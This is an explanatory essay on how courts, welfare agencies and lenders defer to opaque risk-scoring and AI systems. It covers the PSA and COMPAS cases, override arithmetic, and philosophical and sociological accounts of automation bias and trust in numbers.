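# Institutional deference to opaque AI systems in courts, welfare and finance

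## What it means for an institution to defer to a system it cannot inspect

Courts, welfare agencies and financial firms make many of their decisions with the help of computer systems that produce scores, predictions or draft text. A person usually still makes the decision and answers for it, but often cannot see how the system reached its output. Institutional deference means accepting such outputs as a basis for decisions without working out the answer independently. This can be sensible, since no organisation has the staff to check everything and a good system may predict better than the people who use it. It can also repeat one error across every office that uses the system. Philosophers, sociologists, psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied when institutions rely on these systems too heavily, and what a human reviewer adds in those cases.

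### Three decisions and who signs them

In June 2017 a New Jersey judge had to decide whether Hassan Travis, charged with first-degree robbery, should stay in jail until trial. Pretrial staff had assessed Travis using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores the risk posed by people awaiting trial. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), Travis had no convictions and no record of missing court. He scored 1 out of 6, the lowest risk level, both for failing to appear and for new criminal activity. The report still recommended against release because the state's framework required that recommendation for every charge of first-degree robbery. The judge ordered detention for several reasons, including the violence of the offence, the fingerprint evidence and the recommendation itself.

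In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can request an advance on their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record published by the Department for Work and Pensions in December 2025, reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. A machine learning model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in randomly sampled requests as a control group.

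Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, buys home loans from American lenders. A lender that wants to sell it a mortgage can enter the application in Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter software, which returns a recommendation such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution". According to the training module *Desktop Underwriter (DU) Basics*, the lender must still approve or decline the loan, and may assess the risk by hand instead. But the software's output affects who bears a loss on the loan. Under Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties*, an "Approve/Eligible" result with the required accompanying message frees the lender from certain guarantees about the borrower's undisclosed debts.

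The judge had both the scores and a recommendation, the benefits employee has neither, and the lender has a recommendation that comes with a contractual advantage.

### Deference, bias and override

Epistemic deference means accepting a source's answer because the source gave it, without judging the question oneself. A judge who detained a defendant on the recommendation alone would be deferring in this sense. Travis's judge, who also weighed the evidence and the charges, deferred only in part, if at all.

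Over-deference means relying on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. The definition refers to the case at hand because a tool that is reliable on average can still be unreliable for a person whose file contains a mistake. An override is an official's decision to depart from the system's output, and the adherence rate is the share of cases in which officials follow that output.

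Algorithm aversion is the psychological tendency to discount algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking. For example, a clerk who sees no warning on the screen may assume the file is clean. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* addresses this risk by stating that neither the presence nor the absence of its "red flag" messages changes the lender's duty to get the information right.

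Officials may also follow an output they do not believe. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, gives two reasons why operators hesitate to override a system. They fear the consequences if it later proves right, and they feel unqualified to challenge it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. The paper describes this as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendations. That is weak evidence of automation bias, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right, or with one that matched what they would have decided anyway.

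### How a record becomes a score

A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or default on a loan. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the simplest. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, developed it from roughly 750,000 cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool. Staff look up nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and past court attendance. Each fact earns points, and the totals convert to two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest.

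Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the full points tables, which are enough to reproduce the failure-to-appear scores of Jonathan Mercedes, the other defendant in the New Jersey ruling. Mercedes received two assessments because he had two sets of charges, one from a shooting and one from a later drug arrest.

| Factor | Possible points | Shooting charges | Drug charges |
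|---|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed court in past two years | 0, 2 (once) or 4 (more) | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court before that | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total points | 0 to 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Score on the 1–6 scale | | 4 | 5 |

On the new-arrest scale, a pending charge adds 3 points, and this one entry raised Mercedes's score from 4 to the maximum of 6. The trial judge declined to count the shooting charges as pending because, although they were on file by the time of the drug arrest, police had not yet arrested Mercedes for them. The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed that the charges did not fit the definition and treated the judge's decision as correcting a mistake, although it sent the case back on other grounds. The judge could make that correction because anyone can look up what counts as a pending charge and how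 many points it adds.

COMPAS, a commercial product from the company Northpointe (now Equivant), begins with a questionnaire of 137 items. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, set out the steps from the company's own documentation. The software groups answers into subscales, such as history of violence, and then adds the subscales and the person's age together with weights. For violent reoffending the documented formula has this form, where each *w* is an undisclosed weight:

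raw score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The raw score then becomes a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group of other offenders. In the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), ranks of 1 to 4 typically count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The rank shows how a person compares with that group, not the probability that they will reoffend. A person with a 4 looks less risky than about 60 per cent of the group. The leadership of each agency chooses the group, which may be high-risk or low-risk, so the same answers could produce a different rank in a different agency.

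*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, concludes that most risk scores in use rest on old statistical techniques. It identifies only one working example of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results of many decision trees. The simple tools are moderately accurate. For six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, the review reports values of 0.64 to 0.73 on a standard measure, the chance that a tool ranks a random person who goes on to fail above a random person who does not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

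Institutions now also use language models, which draft, summarise and answer questions in ordinary prose. Findings about scores may not apply to language models, because it is hard to define what counts as overriding one. A judge either follows a recommendation to detain or departs from it, but an official who edits a model's draft can change a sentence and still adopt the reasoning.

### Three sources of opacity

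Opacity is the inability of users to see how a system reaches its output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes: secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and the nature of machine learning systems operating at scale.

COMPAS shows that secrecy can hide something simple. If the formula in its guide were right, the lowest scores at each age would fall along a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted scores from Broward County, Florida, and found a bend. By their reconstruction, an extra year of age lowers the raw violence score by about 0.205 for people under 22, but by only 0.025 for people over 48. Northpointe's representatives replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that every agency using the product has full access to its scoring logic. Rudin, Wang and Coker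 (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered that the agency's access does not extend to the person being scored. That seems right, and it shows that opacity is relative, since the same formula can be open to a vendor's client but closed to the defendant and the judge. Wisconsin courts have acknowledged the judge's lack of access since the *Loomis* ruling of 2016 by requiring a warning on COMPAS reports.

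Governments also keep details of their systems secret. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds the architecture of its advances model and most details of its data, under an exemption in freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore depend on the access the department chooses to give them. The IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, reported after a site visit that it was assured, on the basis of information from the department, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model.

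The PSA's scoring method is public, yet a judge who has never studied the points tables sees only a number from 1 to 6. An hour of training would fix that. Training would not fix the problem for a language model or a large collection of decision trees, because even engineers who have the complete model cannot explain how it reached a particular output in a short list of reasons. Disclosure helps with secrecy and training with ignorance, but complexity calls for a different remedy, such as testing the system's outputs against known results or choosing a simpler system.

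Opacity makes overrides worse as well as rarer. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a drug treatment programme that the database does not record. If the judge knows how many points the defendant received for age and past offences, the judge can weigh the programme against them on the same scale. Otherwise, the judge must guess at the adjustment, ignore the score, or accept it more or less unchanged.

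### How an institution defers

An individual can stop deferring to a system at any time, but an institution's deference is built into its procedures, targets, contracts and software, so it can persist even when nobody on the staff trusts the system. The Universal Credit employee does not see the model's rating and so cannot defer to it, but the department has still allowed the model to help choose which requests get a closer look. Its record mentions other requests that are approved automatically. The employee can catch the model's false alarms but never sees most of the frauds it misses. Randomly sampled control cases give the department some view of those.

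New Jersey wrote deference into its court rules when it overhauled its bail system in 2017. One rule allowed judges to treat a recommendation against release as sufficient evidence for detention. The Supreme Court of New Jersey revised the rule in 2018 so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge could no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. Judges must still explain why they depart from a recommendation. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the same court sent a case back because a judge had rejected a recommendation to detain without giving written reasons. This duty makes departing from a recommendation more work than following it, but it also creates a record that others can use to judge whether the departure was sound.

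Under such rules, a judge may be deferring to a policy rather than a prediction. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research maintains that the PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention, and its *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) advises courts never to include detention in the local chart that links scores to release conditions. New Jersey's framework did produce recommendations against release, and in Travis's case it did so contrary to what the scores indicated. A judge who followed that recommendation out of respect for the statistics would have been following a policy about robbery charges that the state's highest court had approved.

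Software can entrench these arrangements. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, combines them with the local chart and prepares the report for the court. To avoid human error, the 2022 requirements prohibit staff from calculating scores by hand. This is a reasonable precaution against arithmetic slips, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice an odd total. Caseload targets act more directly, by limiting the time staff have for each case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, cites earlier work on officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise.

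### Why counting overrides is not enough

An agency may want to show that its staff do more than sign off on a system's answers, perhaps because the law demands real human oversight. It can cite how often they override the system, but that rate proves little, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is right in 850. Three reviewers each check all 1,000.

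| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 | 100% |
| A | 20 | 5 | 15 | 840 | 98% |
| B | 100 | 70 | 30 | 890 | 90% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 80 | 790 | 90% |

Reviewers B and C override the system equally often, but B ends up with 100 more right answers than C. Reviewer A rarely overrides the system and lets 145 of the 150 errors through. Most of A's few overrides are wrong, so the agency would have done slightly better with no reviewer. The final number of right answers is 850, plus the errors corrected, minus the right answers overturned. Review therefore improves the result only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The share is 70 per cent for B, 25 per cent for A and 20 per cent for C.

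An agency can fill in such a table only if it later learns the right answer in each case, which is often impossible. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether detention was necessary. A lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The table also gives all mistakes equal weight, while a court may think it worse to jail a person who would have returned for trial than to release one who would not, or the reverse. If Reviewer B's 30 spoiled answers were the more serious kind of mistake, they could outweigh the 70 corrections.

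## Philosophical arguments for and against deferring to opaque systems

Philosophers debated deference to human experts long before they considered software. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can rationally believe that smoking causes lung cancer without ever having looked at the evidence, because good reasons can be second-hand. A patient who has good reasons to think that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis can rationally believe it, even if the patient cannot follow the doctor's explanation. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in it.

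Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson may raise an objection, but only the expert is competent to judge whether it is good. The layperson can still refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the experts themselves disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, admit to choosing on some basis other than reason.

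Much of this carries over to risk scores. A judge with no training in statistics depends on the designers of the PSA roughly as a patient depends on a doctor, and a vendor's commercial interest is the kind of stake Hardwig had in mind. But Hardwig also held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and for some machine learning systems it is unclear who that would be. Unlike an expert, a risk score also cannot respond to objections, so it stays the same whatever the judge has noticed about the defendant.

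### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) associates the preemption view with the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On this view, when an official accepts that a source is more reliable than they are, the source's answer replaces the official's own reasons rather than adding to them. According to the track-record argument, the main support for this view, officials will be right most often if they adopt the answers of a source that reliably outperforms them, and mixing in their own opinions only reintroduces their errors.

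Lange then applies the same view to "artificial epistemic authorities", systems in a demonstrably better position than their users in some domain. Some philosophers would deny that software can be an authority, since it has no beliefs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Rico Hauswald's reply that AI can be one in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference all resemble those between laypeople and experts. Whether a system is called an authority makes little difference to an agency deciding whether to follow its score.

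Lange rejects preemption for AI, the view that a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. No authority knows everything, so people who discard their own reasons may discard something the authority missed. Lange argues that software increases this risk because its statistical success encourages users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Users also end up with a conclusion but no grounds for it, as when a doctor adopts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it.

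Another objection is that deference may entrench a bad authority, because people who have learned to trust it may lose the means of finding out that it is bad. This could happen in a welfare agency if investigators looked only at the claims a model flagged, without also checking random samples like those in the Universal Credit system.

Human experts often reveal their mistakes by contradicting themselves or breaking the rules of their field. Lange points out that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. A risk score looks the same whether the file behind it is complete or includes someone else's records. With language models, fluent prose can also mislead. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their outputs as often indistinguishable from human judgments, although no process of judging produced them, so that readers may mistake a plausible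 answer for the result of an evaluation.

Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, in which users give the system's output heavy weight but consider it alongside their other reasons. In practice, users defer to the system unless at least one of four grounds for withholding deference applies. The examples here are illustrative and come from courts and lending.

| Ground for withholding deference | Example |
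|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | A court uses a score for missed hearings to predict violence |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | A lender knows that the training data contain few gig workers |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | Another well-tested tool gives the opposite result |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | A defendant's brother has promised to drive them to court |

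This is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Under Lange's rule, an official must defer whenever none of the four grounds applies, even if they disagree with the system. To use the last ground, an official also needs some idea of what information the system used. A judge can check the PSA's nine published factors in a minute, but an official reading a language model's summary of a long file may have no way to tell what the model left out.

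### What a disagreement is worth

A numerical example shows where the two views differ. A system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an official does so 70 per cent of the time. Their errors are assumed to be independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. The right-hand column covers cases in which the official knows that a faulty input, such as another person's conviction in the file, has cut the system's reliability to 50 per cent.

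| Out of 1,000 cases | Sound input | Faulty input |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 350 |
| Only the system right | 270 | 150 |
| Only the official right | 70 | 350 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 150 |
| Disagreements | 340 | 500 |
| Share of disagreements in which the system is right | 79% | 30% |

If the system is right with probability *p* and the official with probability *q*, the fraction of their disagreements in which the system is right is *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

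The sound-input column illustrates the track-record argument with numbers. An official who always defers is right 900 times, and one who never defers is right 700 times. An official who overrides the system in a random half of the disagreements is right 800 times, 100 fewer than by always deferring. The argument does not require the system's errors to be independent of the official's. With the same two success rates, the system is right in at least 75 per cent of the disagreements, and in all of them if it errs only where the official errs too.

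A known fault reverses the advice to defer only if it cuts the system's reliability below the official's own success rate of 70 per cent. If the faulty input had cut it only to 75 per cent, the system would still be right in 56 per cent of the disagreements. The official therefore needs to notice the fault and have some sense of how much it matters. Whether officials can do both is a question for evidence from real cases. The calculation also assumes that the official is still right 70 per cent of the time, which may not be true if the official is reading the same corrupted file.

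A defender of preemption can accept all this by saying that the system is not an authority on a case when it has the facts wrong. The two views then recommend the same action in both columns, but they still differ about confidence. Under strict preemption, the official remains 90 per cent sure of the system's answer, while an official who counts their own dissent as evidence should be only 79 per cent sure. That difference could matter for a decision that needs high certainty, such as an accusation of fraud.

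### Reliability without inspection

Somebody has to establish that the system is right 90 per cent of the time, and computational reliabilism is an account of how to do so without seeing inside it. Durán and Formanek developed it in *Grounds for trust* (2018) for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for any person to check. They borrowed the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrated this with an espresso machine, where one good cup makes another likely only if the machine is reliable.

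Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification that the program correctly implements its mathematical model, and validation of its results against the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

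They add that each source must be reliable in turn. A validation study counts for little if its own data are poor.

On this account, high accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network scored 0.954 on a ranking measure on which the PSA and similar tools reach at most 0.73. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still maintains that facial features cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal. Developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and a correct classification of photographs is not by itself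 a reason to believe anything about the people in them.

Durán uses the case to argue that transparency adds little, since describing how the network sorts faces cannot justify the sorting. This conclusion seems hasty, because learning that a system classifies people as criminals by the curve of their mouths is an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue similarly.

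Institutions will find some of these tests hard to meet, since courts and lenders often never learn the right answer. They must also decide which cases to average over, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time across all applicants may do no better than chance for those with irregular incomes. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, by Smart, James and colleagues, argues that in high-stakes domains reliability does not supply moral justification, and that institutions must surround a system's outputs with robust human processes to provide it.

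### The charge of a double standard

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people already rely on opaque reasoning when the stakes are highest. They evacuate their homes on a forecaster's word and accept medical treatment they could fully understand only by training as doctors. Ross sees transparency as mainly a proxy for trustworthiness. If an institution can establish trustworthiness by other means, it may be ethical to use an opaque system, and insisting on transparency could mean losing real benefits. Ross acknowledges, however, that opacity makes it harder to rule out racial or gender bias.

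Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, interprets Ross as modelling AI systems as if they were human witnesses. Bell defends this method but denies that current systems literally testify. Comparing AI systems with human experts supports a conclusion only to the extent that the two are similar in the ways that matter to it. Doctors can lose their licences and be questioned by colleagues, whereas a scoring tool faces neither check, although the company that sells it may face something comparable.

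Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

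Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful for courts and agencies. One judge's hidden prejudice affects that judge's cases, while a hidden flaw in a shared tool affects every court that uses it. Institutions have also developed appeals, written reasons and cross-examination to deal with human opacity. A judge's written reasons may be a poor record of the judge's thinking, but a higher court can still test whether they support the decision. It therefore makes more sense to compare a system with a judge who must give reasons than with a brain.

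### Reliance with nobody to trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that track records leave out the trust that holds expert communities together. Koskinen adopts the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. Scientists who cannot check a colleague's work trust that colleague to have followed accepted procedures and reported honestly, and they can hold the colleague responsible for failing to do so. When they use an instrument they do not understand, they trust the people who built and understand it.

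Koskinen argues that that arrangement fails when no human being could grasp how an instrument reaches its results, because there is then no accountable person with all the relevant knowledge to trust. One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Researchers found the weakness by attacking the classifiers, and it is still not entirely clear why the attack works. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but objects that they treat trust as mere reliance and don't discuss responsibility.

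The argument is about science and concerns only opacity that comes from complexity. Koskinen sets aside the case of a bank that keeps its lending algorithm secret, since someone at the bank may understand it perfectly well. By that standard, the problem does not arise for the PSA and may not arise for COMPAS, because its maker's staff can know the formula. It does arise for large machine learning systems and language models. An agency can always name an official who is answerable for a decision, but this does not give the official the knowledge that would make trust in them reasonable. Tests and audits reduce the problem without removing it, because an auditor can vouch for the testing and still be unable to say why the system gave a particular answer.

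### Weak and strong automation bias

The arguments so far concern when deference is reasonable. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, ask what is morally wrong with unreasonable deference. They call automation bias weak when people rely on a system's output, or its lack of output, without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong when people know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. Weak bias is a kind of negligence. It does not include cases where an impossible workload prevented checking, since the fault then plausibly lies with whoever set the workload.

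In one example of strong bias from Jovchevski and colleagues, a loan officer thinks a small-business applicant is likely to be creditworthy, but isn't very confident. A scoring system labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with gig-economy incomes, like this applicant, but defers because the system has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that low confidence does not excuse the officer, because the officer had a specific reason to trust the system less in this case. In the earlier table, this means the officer used the sound-input column for a case that may belong in the other column.

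As evidence that strong bias occurs, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as cases of strong bias, but a bad outcome does not by itself show excessive trust. Someone who rightly deferred to the 90 per cent system would still be misled in 70 of 340 disagreements. The better evidence is that switching made the experts' estimates worse more often than it made them better.

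Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational where a system far outperforms people on a task they cannot check. But they argue that in high-stakes decisions the human reviewer has a duty to justify the outcome by first-order reasons, which are facts about the case that bear on whether the action is permissible. A reviewer who saw contrary evidence but followed the system because of its record offers only a second-order reason, a fact about the system. The person affected by the decision then has a reviewer in name only, which they consider more troubling than the same error by a machine openly given the authority to decide.

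Critics of deference blame institutions that make it harder to disagree with a system than to follow it, so that its output becomes the default. This criticism could apply to New Jersey's rule that judges must explain departures from the system's recommendation.

A supporter of preemption will object that a reviewer's independence can harm the people whose cases are under review. In the earlier example, officials who always acted on their own judgment would get 200 more cases wrong per thousand than officials who always deferred, and the people in those cases might prefer an accurate machine to a conscientious human. Jovchevski and colleagues can answer that the duty allows a reviewer to follow the system after real reflection. That answer works if reflection identifies the cases in which the system is wrong. If it does not, an institution has to choose between accuracy and a human judgment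 on each person, and the case for human judgment is stronger for detention than for a small benefit advance.

### Reasons for the person affected

Suppose the loan officer's applicant asks why the lender said no. Under strict preemption, an honest reply would be that the system predicts defaults better than the staff do and rated the application high risk. On Lange's view, the lender would have to confirm that staff had looked for reasons not to defer, and they would have found one in the known gap in the data. A computational reliabilist would want test results, preferably for people with similar incomes. Ross could accept such evidence instead of an explanation of how the system works. Koskinen's argument implies that the applicant should also be able to reach someone who understands the system and is accountable for it. Jovchevski and colleagues would require facts about the applicant's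 finances that justify the refusal.

An essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, recommends that public agencies using AI keep the standard of explanation that already applies to human decisions. The agency then remains fully responsible however it reached the decision, which people can question in ordinary language. Under this approach, publishing the mathematics would not meet the duty to explain, and an agency could meet that duty with a system whose mathematics nobody can follow.

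Reasons of this kind also make decisions more accurate. An applicant who is told that their income halved in March can explain that a client paid late, whereas a system's track record gives them little to correct. The person affected is often the only one who knows that an input is wrong, and in the earlier calculation that knowledge lowered the system's share of the disagreements from 79 to 30 per cent. Correcting a stated reason helps only if that reason affected the decision. An official who cannot see why a system produced a high-risk label may give a plausible but unrelated reason, and the applicant will refute it and still be refused. To avoid this, an institution needs either a system whose grounds it can state or an official who decides on the stated facts and changes the decision when they turn out to be false.

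## Sociological explanations of why institutions trust numbers and models

Sociologists and political scientists study why officials and organisations defer to a system, while philosophers ask whether they are right to. Many of the sociological and political explanations come from studies of accountants, engineers or missile designers rather than of AI. Each still implies something about which courts, agencies and lenders will rely too heavily on a system, and some of these implications conflict.

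### Numbers as an answer to distrust

The historian Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that people adopt impersonal rules when others distrust their judgment. A close-knit group can rely on unwritten know-how, but people who have to satisfy strangers need a method that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

In one of Porter's examples, leaders of the American accounting profession argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on an accountant's judgment. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Porter concludes that accounting was a relatively weak profession, since an elite is entitled to use its discretion in matters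 of public interest.

The US Army Corps of Engineers also gave up discretion under attack. From 1936, it could build a flood-control project only after finding that the benefits exceeded the costs. The calculations could stay loose while friendly congressional committees reviewed them. Then electricity companies and railways, which objected to public dams and canals, questioned the Corps about its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. The Corps also fought the Bureau of Reclamation over a dam on California's Kings River, and their methods of counting benefits gave contradictory results. To avoid more fights, the government moved towards uniform methods, and both agencies lost some freedom in planning.

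If Porter is right, officials with low standing and hostile critics will be the first to adopt scores and the least likely to depart from them. A benefits caseworker would defer to scores more than a judge would, and any agency would defer more after a scandal. Some fields adopt rigorous methods before they face such pressure. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), a blog review of Porter's book, gives the example of experimental psychology, which did so to strengthen its public standing.

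Opaque systems don't fit this explanation well, because the Corps had to spell out its methods when opponents attacked its numbers. In *The Crisis of Expertise*, Eyal (2019) finds a similar ideal of openness among the designers of early expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules. The designers hoped these programs would make expert knowledge "explicit and public". One of them, MYCIN, used 500 rules to help doctors choose antibiotics. A secret formula or a large machine learning model is impersonal but not explicit. If distrust drives adoption, agencies under attack should prefer a published points table such as the PSA to a proprietary product such as COMPAS. Agencies that accept a secret formula probably want something else from it, such as savings in staff time or protection from blame.

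### Professions that defend their territory

In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, the sociologist Abbott (1998) starts from competition between occupations. A profession has recognised control over certain tasks, called its jurisdiction, and rivals keep trying to take parts of it. In the early twentieth century, insurance companies were taking over the guaranteeing of property titles from American lawyers, while lawyers were taking bill collection from non-lawyers. Strong professions should therefore be expected to resist a tool that moves their decisions elsewhere.

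Abbott adds that expertise can be built into objects and organisations as well as held by people. Printed forms, for example, have let people do legal work without lawyers for centuries. In the 1990s Abbott did not consider such objects a major threat to the professions, because they had mostly taken over routine work and the professions often controlled them. Abbott saw organisations as a greater threat because they could handle complex work and often belonged to outsiders. Both reasons for worrying less about objects have since weakened. Language models can now summarise prose across large collections of documents, which Abbott had observed no software could do, and outside companies own COMPAS and the leading language models.

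Professions also deliberately hand over parts of their work. Carrigan (2023), in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, recalls Abbott's observation that professionals often direct the work and leave its delivery to another group, as when nurses treat patients under a doctor's guidance. Judges who followed this pattern would be more willing to let software draft an order than assess a defendant's risk. Language models make these tasks hard to separate, because a draft order may already contain an assessment.

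Porter's and Abbott's theories lead to the same prediction when a profession is both secure and trusted, or neither, but to different predictions when it is only one of the two.

| | Few outside critics | Hostile outside critics |
|---|---|---|
| Secure profession | Both: officials keep their discretion | Porter: officials accept rules. Abbott: officials resist |
| Insecure profession | Porter: informal judgment survives. Abbott: a rival or employer can impose the tool | Both: officials defer |

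The historical evidence is mixed on whether a secure profession gives way to hostile critics. The Corps had powerful friends in Congress and still gave way. British actuaries in the nineteenth century successfully resisted similar pressure to state the criteria behind their decisions. The Kings River dispute also fits Abbott's account quite well, since two agencies were fighting over who would do a job and used their benefit calculations against each other.

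Porter's argument has a circularity that makes the two explanations harder to test against each other. Porter writes that accountants' deference to routines "displays their lack of elite status", but also uses that lack of status to explain the deference. A fair test needs a separate measure of the profession's strength, such as security of tenure or control over entry.

They may also explain different stages. Outside distrust could lead a court to adopt a score, and judges with enough professional strength could then ignore it. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation formally adopts a tool but its staff do not use it in their decisions. Porter observes something similar among accountants, who make many judgments that appear to be routine computation. Researchers therefore have to watch how officials decide, because adoption figures do not show whether they use the tool.

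### Who is in a position to check a model

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. Contributory experts can do the work of a field, while interactional experts can only discuss it fluently, having spent a long time talking with contributory experts. Eyal gives the example of an interactional expert who could talk convincingly with a plumber about drains and wrenches but could not fix a pipe.

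People can sometimes judge work they cannot do themselves. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's book, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without any experience of tiling. Collins and Evans call this technical connoisseurship and hold that it rests on interactional expertise alone. An official could in principle judge a risk model in this way, but the necessary fluency takes many hours of contact with the people who build models, more than a short vendor course provides. Officials without that fluency have to judge the model by what they know of the people recommending it. Agencies whose own statisticians work alongside caseworkers should therefore catch faults sooner than agencies that buy a finished product.

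Eyal objects that this scheme is one-sided, since it credits specialists with all the relevant knowledge and leaves outsiders to imitate it. In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto hill farms in Cumbria, northern England. Government scientists confidently predicted that the contamination would last no more than three weeks, but some sheep still had elevated levels six years later. The scientists understood caesium but knew little about the hill soils or where the sheep grazed. The farmers knew much more about some of this. Claimants and caseworkers may similarly have knowledge that specialists lack when a model processes irregular wages incorrectly.

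Distance from a model's construction may also affect how much people trust it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance. The makers of the technology had doubts because they knew about its awkward test results and assumptions. People who were committed to the technology but had not produced the knowledge behind it had the fewest doubts, while opponents of the programme and supporters of rival technologies had the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the committed group sits in a dip between the other two, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

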